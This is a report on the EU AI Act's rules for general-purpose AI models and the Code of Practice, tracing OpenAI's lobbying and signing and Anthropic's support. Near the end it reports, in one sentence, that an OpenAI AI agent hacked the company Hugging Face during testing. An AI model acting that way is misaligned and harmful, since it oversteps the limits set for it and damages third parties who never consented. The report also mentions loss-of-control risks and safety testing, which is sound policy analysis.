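# How AI developers have responded to the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

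## What the rules require and what signing the Code means

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Companies that offer such models in Europe have had legal duties under Chapter V since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine them for breaches since 2 August 2026. Companies may also sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI, the developer of Grok, signed one of its three chapters.

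A company that signs the Code can still lobby to weaken the law behind it, and one that refuses to sign can still obey that law.

### Why the law covers models at all

The Act's drafters first set out to regulate only applications of AI, such as software that sorts job applicants. According to Bertuzzi's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, policymakers decided to cover the underlying large language models as well after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

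Rules for applications alone would have left a gap. For example, a firm that sells a recruitment tool could have to explain to a regulator how it works, despite knowing little about the underlying model, which it licenses from another company. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this dependence as the reason for the documentation duties. The copyright duties are based on the vast amounts of text, images and video used in training, and the safety duties on "systemic risks", which are risks specific to the most advanced models that can have a significant impact on the EU market.

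The Act defines a general-purpose model loosely, by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of tasks, and gives companies no test to run. The guidelines add a test based on training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That much compute is typical for a model with about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A system that can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP, while a versatile model is covered even if its training compute was below the threshold. The guidelines do not bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

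The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. According to the European Commission's published answers on the guidelines, a business that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and even then it has to document only its changes.

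### The duties

Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, every provider must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including how the company trained and tested it and the results of its evaluations, and hand this on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations;
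- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting the opt-outs by which rights holders can reserve their works against automated text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The training data summary is the only document that providers must publish. The technical documentation goes to the AI Office and the product information goes to business customers, so outsiders have little other evidence of whether a company complies.

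Developers who release models under a free and open-source licence get a partial exemption. They do not have to keep the documentation for authorities, write the information for companies building on the model, or appoint a representative. To qualify, the licence must allow anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model, the developer must not monetise it, and the weights (the trained parameters), the architecture and the usage information must all be public. The exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training data summary. Models that carry systemic risk get no exemption, even if they are open-source.

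The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the level at which a model normally counts as general-purpose. The legal criterion in *Article 51* is "high impact capabilities", for which compute is a proxy, and an imperfect one according to the Commission's guidelines. The Commission can therefore designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must adjust the threshold when changes in technology make that necessary. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue at that point that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

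Under these rules, the Commission depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil-society groups objected that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

Article 55, which Eduverse reprints in *General-purpose AI models*, sets extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules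 and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the harms these duties target, including cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, harmful manipulation, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
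| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative (non-EU providers) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public training data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

### Who wrote the Code and what is in it

Article 55 uses phrases like "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" without indicating what would satisfy a regulator. The Code is meant to supply that detail. The AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 attendees (European Commission, *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024). Independent experts appointed by the Office led four working groups and had a first draft ready by 14 November (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence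 Code of Practice*, 2024). The final text was planned for May 2025 but came out on 10 July, after two more drafts and a good deal of lobbying. The duties began three weeks later.

Most of the Code is about safety. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counted 40 measures in the final version, five of them on copyright. Another three cover transparency, leaving 32 for the Safety and Security chapter. The chairs of three of the four working groups put their names to that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). They are Matthias Samwald, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

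The Transparency chapter mostly concerns documentation. Signatories fill in a standard form for each model before release, update it as needed and keep older versions. They have to answer requests for the relevant parts, generally within 14 days, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*.

The Copyright chapter commits signatories to a written policy and some specific conduct. *AI Act*, by the law firm UGGC Avocats, lists the main points: copy only lawfully available material, respect opt-outs, guard against outputs that infringe copyright, and give rights holders a contact point for complaints. Signatories must honour opt-outs in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which parts of a website to leave alone. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, they must also honour other appropriate machine-readable signals if a standards body has adopted them or rights holders use them widely.

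The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies with systemic-risk models, and it is by far the most demanding. Its core is the safety framework, a written policy on how the company assesses systemic risks, reduces them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The law firm Kennedys stresses that the company must complete a full round of risk assessment and mitigation before it places the model on the market. Other commitments cover security against theft and the company's internal organisation. Commitment 8, for example, requires a provider to assign four responsibilities to particular people or bodies: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Companies evidently needed help with this, because in October 2026, fifteen months after the Code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation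 in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a detailed checklist for that one measure.

Even so, the chapter leaves the hardest judgements to the companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against, since providers still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Two companies could both follow the chapter and tolerate quite different amounts of risk.

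The AI Office has one forum for narrowing such differences, the Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs. Membership is optional, though most signatories have joined, and it meets at least once a year, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, members discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, by which a company reserves the right to proceed because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. The AI Office told them to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, as CADE Project reports in *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The Taskforce cannot turn this guidance into a rule.

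### The choices open to a company

The Commission prefers that developers sign the Code in full. It and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. In its answers to questions about signing, the Commission promises that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code. It also promised that, until August 2026, it would treat a signatory that had not yet put every measure in place as acting in good faith. If the Commission fines a signatory, the Act requires it to take the company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

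Signing the Code does not give a company a presumption of compliance. Article 53 attaches that presumption only to harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that European standards bodies write, although UGGC Avocats wrote that signatories would enjoy it. Until such a standard exists, a provider may "rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance, which is weaker because the company still has to show that it does what it promised. A signature is a statement of intent, and the company can withdraw it at any time. Signing also commits some companies to much less than others. A small firm whose models stay far below 10^25 FLOP can leave out the longest chapter, on safety and security. If it signs that chapter anyway, the Commission expects it to specify which of its models the measures will cover.

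A company may also opt out of individual chapters, but it gets the Code's benefits only for the chapters it signed. xAI, for example, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright separately.

Meta refused to sign the Code, which is lawful. Article 53 requires a provider that does not sign to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In practice the Code is still hard to avoid, because the Commission expects non-signatories to report their measures and explain why they suffice. It suggests they do this with a gap analysis that compares those measures with the Code's. It also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do.

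The remaining option is to keep a model out of Europe. The Act regulates only models on the EU market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains, so a provider that never offers a model there has no obligations for it under Chapter V. But "placing on the market" is a broad term that covers access through a programming interface, downloads, cloud services and integration into an app. In an earlier set of answers, the European Commission (2024) said that a model inside the provider's own product also counts, except for internal uses that are not essential to any product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. Providers can also delay a European release, and Bertuzzi expects that some advanced models may reach Europe a few weeks after other markets while companies finish their compliance work.

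### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other fourteen are Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The page listed xAI separately, as a signatory to only one chapter. Meta was not listed, nor were DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers.

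The list used to be longer. The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, as Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. An earlier version of the Commission's page listed 28 names plus xAI, and the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* gave the same total of 29 around the time the Taskforce began. A copy of the page stored on 1 August 2026 shows the list at its present length. AI Studio Delta had joined, and eight small firms were gone: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing.

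The Commission does not explain on its page why the eight signatories are no longer listed, but the rules allow several explanations. Signatories can withdraw, the Commission lists only those that agree to appear, and the Code is open only to actual or potential providers of general-purpose models. None of the eight is a known developer of such models, so the most likely explanation, though only a guess, is that they had nothing for the Code to cover and that they or the AI Office removed their names before enforcement began. No major developer left, so the shorter list is poor evidence that the industry is retreating.

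The labelling code, a separate voluntary code from 2026 on marking AI-generated content, has a much longer list of more than 180 signatories. A company said to have "signed the EU's AI code" may have signed only that one.

### Dates, powers and fines

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. In late 2026, a company may therefore have to comply fully for a new model but not yet for an older one that it still sells. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk applications to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change these dates.

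The AI Office can learn of problems from several directions. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on a provider's model, and a panel of 60 independent scientists can alert it to a risky model. Its means of response, from mildest to most severe, are these:

1. Technical compliance dialogues, which are informal talks with a provider. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes them as "a first tool of choice", and the AI Office was already holding them before August 2026.
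2. A formal request for information or documents under Article 91. The AI Office sent its first on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.
3. An evaluation of the model by the Commission itself under Article 92, for which the provider has to give access.
4. A demand under Article 93 that the provider reduce a risk or otherwise correct its conduct.
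5. A demand that the provider restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

The European Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives an incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information, refuses access to a model or ignores a corrective measure. *Article 101*, in the Commission's text, caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so one with €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can challenge a fine at the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

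## OpenAI: lobbying for lighter rules, then signing

OpenAI spent 2022 and 2023 lobbying against parts of the draft AI Act, and its chief executive briefly suggested that the company might leave Europe over them. In July 2025 it became the first American developer to announce that it would sign the Code. The draft law had changed a great deal by then, much more than OpenAI's requests to European lawmakers had.

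### The 2022 white paper

According to Fortune (2023), the Commission's original proposal did not deal with general-purpose AI and gave chatbots only minimal transparency duties. It reserved strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as biometric identification and the management of critical infrastructure. A high-risk system would need a conformity assessment, a check that it meets those requirements, before going on the market. In May 2022 France held the presidency of the Council, where member states' governments negotiate EU laws, and on 13 May it proposed bringing general-purpose AI into the law's scope.

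The following month, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, they worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. An official who knew of the talks later complained that OpenAI had not explained what good regulation would look like.

In September 2022, OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules in a seven-page white paper for Commission and Council officials. The public learned of it only in June 2023, when Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported on documents that TIME magazine had obtained through freedom of information requests. TIME published the white paper in full.

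OpenAI mainly argued that GPT-3, then its language model, was not high-risk "by itself", although customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI sold access through a programming interface, so it could vet customers, monitor what they did and stop abuse. For example, it would not support a customer using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but it might support one using it to suggest wording for a job advert that a person then reviewed.

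The French text already exempted providers that explicitly ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions. But a second clause withdrew the exemption if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI feared that all its systems would lose the exemption by default, since people can misuse any general-purpose model. It also argued that the clause discouraged companies from looking for misuse, because a company that never looked would have no reason to expect any and would keep its exemption. OpenAI proposed to exempt providers that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it.

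The point about incentives is good, but the proposed fix would have left the provider to carry out the assessments and judge which steps were reasonable. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital-rights group Access Now, told Perrigo that OpenAI was in effect saying "trust us to self-regulate". He said the company boasted of its safety measures but objected when lawmakers proposed making them a legal minimum.

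OpenAI called the Act a "key mechanism" for ensuring that companies build and use AI safely. It wanted a fast procedure for adding uses to the Act's high-risk list as well as removing them. It told TIME that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers.

### Altman's threat to leave

OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after sending the paper, and the chatbot's popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). On 31 March 2023 OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to Commission officials. The wording under discussion that spring could still have put ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the high-risk category.

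On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters at University College London that the company could "cease operating" in the EU. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that he said OpenAI would try to comply and would leave only if it could not, because "there are technical limits to what's possible". He called the law "not inherently flawed" but criticised the high-risk designation, as the white paper did.

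Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner championing the Act, answered the next day that the rules protected citizens and "cannot be bargained", as ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to 'leave Europe' over AI regulations* reports. On 26 May, two days after his threat, Altman tweeted that OpenAI had "no plans to leave".

Altman probably never expected OpenAI to leave Europe. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* reports that he told Reuters the draft at the time "would be overregulating, but we have heard it's going to get pulled back". If he expected the draft to be softened, he had reason to criticize it publicly but little reason to plan an exit.

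Eight days before the London remark, Altman had urged the US Congress to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences. Critics saw this as hypocritical, since licensing is stricter than most of what the EU was considering. But the two positions are compatible if Altman wanted strict rules for a few very capable models and light ones for the rest. The high-risk label would have applied to all of OpenAI's general-purpose systems, including GPT-3.

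On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament approved a text without the high-risk wording. The text gave developers of "foundation models" (powerful systems trained on large quantities of data) a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks, preventing illegal output and disclosing the use of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported this separate category. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group.

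### OpenAI's requests and the final law

Chander was judging the Parliament's negotiating position. TIME called that text final, but the Parliament still had to negotiate with the Council, and the EU did not adopt the Act until 2024. The table compares the white paper with the Act as adopted.

| Subject | OpenAI's request in 2022 | The Act as adopted in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | Exempt providers that rule out high-risk uses, check for misuse and act against it | Models are not high-risk by default, but every provider has duties under Chapter V | Partly met |
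| Content that could pass as human-made | Rely on disclosure rules, with no new high-risk category | Disclosure and marking rules, with no such category | Met |
| Safety updates | No new conformity assessment after a change that improves safety | No general exception for safety, but changes planned at the first assessment do not trigger another | Partly met |
| Hiring and education | Cover only systems with a material effect on people's opportunities | Systems that do not materially influence decisions are exempt, unless they profile people | Largely met |

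OpenAI succeeded in keeping general-purpose models out of the high-risk category. Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI* explains that the Act does not class these models as high-risk, because they have so many possible uses, and gives their providers a separate set of duties. A company that builds a hiring tool on GPT-5 may still have a high-risk product. OpenAI did not get the exemption it had drafted. It had offered to look for misuse and reduce it in return for staying outside the strict rules, but Article 55 requires much the same conduct for any model with systemic risk, backed by fines. The Act also requires a copyright policy and a public training data summary, neither of which OpenAI had discussed in 2022. The final rules are lighter than the drafts that OpenAI fought, but stricter than both its own proposal and the Commission's original one.

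The Parliament's rapporteurs had proposed treating a system as high-risk if its text "would falsely appear to a person to be human generated". OpenAI objected that this covered GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E merely because they could produce such output. It suggested that the Act's disclosure article could require measures such as watermarking instead. The disclosure duties took effect in August 2026.

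The request about updates mattered less to OpenAI than to its customers. The company conceded in a footnote that it might never need a conformity assessment as a provider of general-purpose systems, though businesses building on its models might. OpenAI wanted to be able to fix a model's handling of hate speech, for instance, without waiting for a new assessment, and it offered to roll back any change that caused harm. The Code later took a similar approach to models. Under OpenAI's current policy, which follows the Code, the company does not have to update its safety report on a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer".

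OpenAI's examples for hiring and education were software that drafts job descriptions and software that drafts exam questions for teachers to edit. The draft Act could have covered both, because it listed "advertising vacancies" and "assessing students". Leufer told Perrigo that the exemption in the Parliament's text "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The adopted Act keeps a similar exemption.

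Many others were lobbying for the same thing, so this doesn't prove that the white paper caused the changes. Microsoft and Google wanted the burden to fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk task. In September 2022, the month of OpenAI's paper, a group of industry associations published BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, a joint response to the French proposal. A month later, the US government warned that the risk-management duties would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible" for all general-purpose providers to meet, in a document quoted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

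The US government's argument differed somewhat from OpenAI's. It said that suppliers might have little view of how customers used their systems, while OpenAI said that it could see what its customers did and was already policing them. OpenAI's account weakens the claim that providers cannot manage such risks.

### The decision to sign

Two years later, OpenAI complained about the volume of European regulation. In April 2025 it published an *EU Economic Blueprint*, which urged the EU to simplify its digital rules and increase its computing capacity by at least 300% by 2030. The blueprint supported the AI Act, according to Heise's *OpenAI writes economic blueprint for the EU*, but counted 100 laws and 270 regulators that affect AI across the member states. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations* quotes its warning against a strategy that "nurtures AI growth in some areas while hindering adoption in others".

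The Code came out on 10 July. OpenAI was still studying the text the next day, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that OpenAI had committed to the Code by that evening, making it the second leading developer to do so, after Mistral AI. Google and Meta had not yet decided.

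The only formal condition in OpenAI's announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, was that the AI Board approve "the current version". This protected OpenAI against late changes to the text. The Commission and the Board endorsed the Code without reopening it, and OpenAI was on the first official list of signatories on 1 August.

OpenAI said it signed mainly because it was committed to offering Europeans "capable, accessible, and secure AI models" and because the Code reinforced what it already did. As examples, it listed its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks introduced in 2023 and updated in April 2025, and its "system cards", the reports on a model's abilities and tested risks that accompany major releases. It also mentioned outside testers, published safety results and its support for two earlier international agreements on AI safety.

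It did not mention the lighter scrutiny and smaller fines that, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), signatories could expect. OpenAI also had a large business to protect, since by its own account EU countries were among its top markets for subscribers, developers and business customers. At least one of these considerations probably played a part in its decision to sign.

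The rest of the announcement was about growth. OpenAI complained that regulation had too often "taken the limelight" in Europe and said it was time to "flip the script". It asked for compliance to be as simple as possible for European start-ups and small firms, and presented this as help for them rather than for itself. It also wanted the EU to examine how its rules affect the supply of energy and training data. OpenAI had a clear interest in the supply of training data, having just agreed to a chapter on copyright.

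With its signature OpenAI launched a European version of "OpenAI for Countries", its programme of partnerships with governments. The plans were at very different stages:

- OpenAI had submitted expressions of interest in joining consortiums for the EU's AI gigafactories, which are large publicly backed data centres. It described these projects as early-stage.
- It was already working with Estonia to bring ChatGPT Edu, its product for schools and universities, to secondary schools across the country.
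- It wanted new partnerships with governments on public services, and offered to store data in the EU and adapt ChatGPT to local languages.
- It was "interested in helping to raise" national funds for AI start-ups, but named no country and no sum.
- It would hold a policy hackathon in Brussels in September with Allied for Startups, an association that had also signed the industry paper of 2022.

The announcement thus committed OpenAI to little new spending, but some of the plans went ahead. About 20,000 Estonian students and 3,000 teachers gained access to ChatGPT Edu from September 2025, according to OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026). The hackathon, which OpenAI had announced when it signed the code, brought together 63 people from business, government and research. The Decoder reported that it produced 20 proposals, many of them for simpler and more uniform EU rules.

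### OpenAI since signing

OpenAI kept pressing for lighter rules in 2026. In its January blueprint, it noted that it had been the first US developer to sign the Code, and welcomed the Commission's steps to ease compliance timelines "for local players". It asked for "continued discipline" in simplifying regulation and warned that Europe "must not stand in its own way". The delay the EU later granted in the Digital Omnibus did not cover OpenAI's own duties as a model provider.

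OpenAI joined the Signatory Taskforce, which first met on 30 January 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*, named it as a member alongside Google and Microsoft. OpenAI's influence there is hard to judge. CADE Project's account of the July meeting reports the AI Office's positions but does not attribute any position to a named company.

The most concrete result of OpenAI's signature is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, ten months after signing and two months before enforcement began. It publicly summarises the safety framework that the Code requires, and also serves as OpenAI's framework under a Californian law on frontier AI. It names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of the company's systemic-risk models in the EU and makes that subsidiary's board responsible for overseeing systemic risk.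 OpenAI will review the framework at least once a year and draw up a plan to correct any failure to follow the Code.

The framework also shows a gap between signing the Code and complying with it. It sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which the Code also covers, and OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring use after release may be the best way to deal with such risks, because testing a model beforehand reveals little about, for example, an influence campaign. That is reasonable, but the Code requires signatories to assess systemic risks before release. At the July Taskforce meeting, the AI Office presented the analysis of real-world use as a complement to those evaluations, not a replacement.

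On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI restated its position in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). It said it had contributed to and endorsed both the Code and the labelling code, and that rules must be "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based". It also said it had been working since May with European cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, and was giving them its most advanced cyber models. Tom Duff Gordon, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told Bertuzzi at the start of enforcement that OpenAI had "collaborated closely" with the Commission on the Act and would continue to do so, and he neither made threats nor asked for a delay.

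OpenAI's help page, *EU AI Act*, has a form that business customers can use to request model documentation and rights holders can use to file complaints under the Copyright chapter. The page also links to OpenAI's training data summaries, though critics have disputed how the company handled GPT-5. Relations with Brussels have since become more difficult because the Commission has questioned OpenAI about one of its AI agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

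### Did OpenAI change its mind?

There is some evidence that OpenAI changed its view. In 2022 it wanted its own safety measures to earn it an exemption, but it now accepts evaluations, incident reports and documentation duties under a regulator that can fine it. Asked about the white paper in 2023, OpenAI said that the Act had "evolved substantially" and that it had spoken publicly about the technology's advancing capabilities. GPT-3 was far weaker than the models that followed, and OpenAI could honestly have concluded that the newer ones needed more oversight.

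OpenAI had probably not been won over to heavier regulation, because it kept asking for lighter rules. It did so in April 2025, in the announcement that it would sign, and again in January 2026. Its main objection in 2022 and 2023 was to the high-risk label, which lawmakers dropped before OpenAI signed anything, and the company did not change its position on that point.

The change in the law does not fully explain why OpenAI signed, since Meta benefited from the same change and refused. OpenAI also faced a different choice than in 2022, when it could still hope to change the text. By July 2025, its duties would take effect in three weeks whether or not it signed, and the only remaining question was how to show that it met them. Signing was the more predictable way to do that, and it probably added little work because OpenAI already had a safety policy and regularly published test results.

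That explanation best fits the safety and transparency chapters. OpenAI listed no existing practice that matched the copyright chapter, and its announcement did not mention copyright.

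## Anthropic: support for the Code

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced on 21 July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. OpenAI had made the same announcement ten days earlier, after years of trying to soften the law. Anthropic presented the Code as an extension of its existing safety policies.

### The July 2025 statement

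In its statement, Anthropic endorsed the Code's principles of "transparency, safety and accountability" and said it had long championed them. The statement focused mostly on the Safety and Security chapter. Anthropic said the chapter's safety frameworks would build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a policy on catastrophic risks that it first published in September 2023. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic set no formal condition for signing. The statement did not mention copyright, but Anthropic later signed that chapter too.

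Anthropic also argued that flexible safety standards can leave room for innovation. Developers are still working out how to assess the risks in the Code, and different risks need different methods, so a rule that fixed the methods now would soon be out of date. As evidence, Anthropic cited its own revisions to the RSP, which it had changed several times in less than two years. The most recent revision clarified which attackers its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for its more capable models, had to withstand.

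This is a good argument for rules that can change, but a company that can redefine which attackers count can also shorten the list. Anthropic's evidence about innovation was weaker. It cited a forecast that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s, and examples of AI in use, such as drug discovery at Novo Nordisk and public access to the European Parliament's archives. These examples suggest that AI is useful, but they don't show whether safety rules slow its development.

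Anthropic said the Act and the Code would help Europe "if thoughtfully implemented", but did not explain what would count as thoughtful. It wanted the Code to keep up with new technology, and said that industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which it co-founded, had a critical role in setting common practices. The Code already gave companies a lot of flexibility. For example, signatories can replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective (full text in Zacherl, *Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic was therefore probably more worried about how the AI Office would apply the Code than about its wording.

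### What the Code added to Anthropic's policy

Under the RSP, Anthropic already tested what a model could do and added stronger safeguards once the model reached certain thresholds. The Code works in much the same way but calls the thresholds "systemic risk tiers". For Anthropic, the Code mainly added more kinds of risk and more duties towards outsiders. The table compares the Code with Anthropic's voluntary practice, as described in July 2026 on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its commitments (Anthropic, 2026).

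| Subject | Anthropic's voluntary practice | The Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with formal thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Reports | Public reports on models and their risks | A detailed report to the AI Office before release, plus updates |
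| Outside testing | Testing by organisations that Anthropic works with | Free access for an adequate number of independent evaluators |
| Incidents | Channels for users and staff to report problems | Reports of serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay |
| The policy itself | Published, and revised when Anthropic chooses | Unredacted copy to the AI Office within five business days, and a review at least every 12 months |

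The report to the AI Office is probably the largest addition. It must explain why the signatory considers the model's risks acceptable and what would make that justification fail. It must also describe how the signatory plans to develop the model over the next six months. For each relevant test, the signatory must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, which let officials judge whether it has summarised its results fairly.

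Anthropic already worked with outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The Code goes further by requiring access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, and to the model's written reasoning where it exists. A company can skip this access if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. It normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

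The Code also allows a signatory to continue developing, selling or using a model only if the signatory finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin.

### The compliance framework and the RSP

Anthropic took about five months to publish a framework written for regulators. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared companies' policies with the Code in *Indicator Risk Governance* and still used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's RSP.

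Anthropic introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 as its response to SB 53, the Californian law on frontier AI that OpenAI's framework also addresses. Anthropic describes it as its framework for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". That description does not name the EU, but the framework covers all four risks in the Code's column of the table. SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, so the section on harmful manipulation most likely comes from the Code. Anthropic says it assesses models in tiers for each of the four risks, whereas OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation.

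A developer could plausibly use one document to comply with both the AI Act and SB 53. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, draws mainly on the Code and, to a lesser extent, on SB 53 and existing company policies.

Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a separate, voluntary policy that may go beyond the law or differ from it. In February 2026 it revised the RSP to reflect what it called its "current understanding of AI", and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, cited that decision in November 2026 when it organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

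The Code's rule for stopping still applies, and Anthropic cannot rewrite it. The rule is weaker than it looks because Anthropic judges which risks are acceptable. But the AI Office receives that judgement and can question it, and has already discouraged companies from citing a rival's release. The Code may therefore now constrain Anthropic more than the company's own policy does.

### Watermarked text

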